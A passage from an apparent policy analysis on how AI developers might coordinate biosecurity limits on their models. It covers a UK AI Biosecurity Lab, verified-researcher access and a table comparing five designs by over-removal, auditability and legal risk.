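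The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab may be the first place to try an intermediate design. The government announced the lab in October 2026 with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists the companies' contributions. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" trusted access to its models. The lab's staff may therefore use restricted models from several companies, and those companies could start by accepting a single check on each employee.

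The lab is less well placed to write the floor. The government wants it to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, and the announcement gives it no role in deciding what models should know. It will be an independent non-profit, but up to two thirds of its announced resources will come from two companies whose models a floor would restrict. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of its remit had yet to emerge. Its scientists could still record which vaccine tasks the public models fail, to help a panel see where a floor removed or blocked too much.

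Foreign researchers also depend on US government decisions. According to Anthropic's notices about Mythos 5, the model became unavailable for a time, and the company then restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

If the public floor covered the vaccine technique, E would keep refusing the public and F would start refusing them too. Verified vaccine researchers could use either model. To serve those researchers, D would have to restore the technique or supply papers on it. A student without a recognised employer would lose access everywhere.

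The panel and scientists whose requests a model had blocked would be good sources of proposed changes. Developers could apply changes to hosted models within days, and the panel could add a topic before reviewing it, because verified users could keep working during the review. If F delayed its public screen, anyone could still ask F about the technique. If F screened promptly but vetted slowly, its scientists would have a reason to leave.

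### How the five designs compare

The table assumes that most large developers take part. Every design is less effective against users who switch to models outside the agreement or to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

| Design | Users who switch | Shared errors | Over-removal | Auditability | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common floor | Stopped on floor topics only | Confined to the floor | Small if the list stays narrow | Good on floor topics, poor on the rest | Low to moderate if voluntary, higher if binding |
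| Shared test, separate filters | Stopped on tested topics if every model passes | Topics the test omits | Varies, so auditors must also test ordinary biology | Strongest on what models still know | Low, but higher if developers agree not to release models that fail |
| Published reasons | Hardly affected, and the statements show them where to go | Fewest | Varies, but scientists can see and dispute it | Each developer against its own statement | Low if each decides alone |
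| Shared gaps | Stopped where developers find and fix a gap | Mistaken reports can spread | High if developers copy without review | Poor for outsiders | Low for missed documents, high for plans for future models |
| Public floor, verified access | Stopped on floor topics unless they pass vetting | The floor's errors, plus vetting errors if companies share checks | Small for verified users, larger for everyone else | Auditors must test both versions and the vetting | As for a floor, and higher if companies jointly exclude users |

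The designs can be combined. A floor needs a test to show that its members meet it, and reports of gaps could lead to new entries on the list. A developer that refused to join the floor could still publish its reasons.

A combined agreement would be as legally risky as its riskiest part, usually the promise to remove listed topics. Developers could therefore start with the test and the gap reports while asking the Justice Department for its view of the promise. By starting this way, they would also learn how often their filters miss the same documents.
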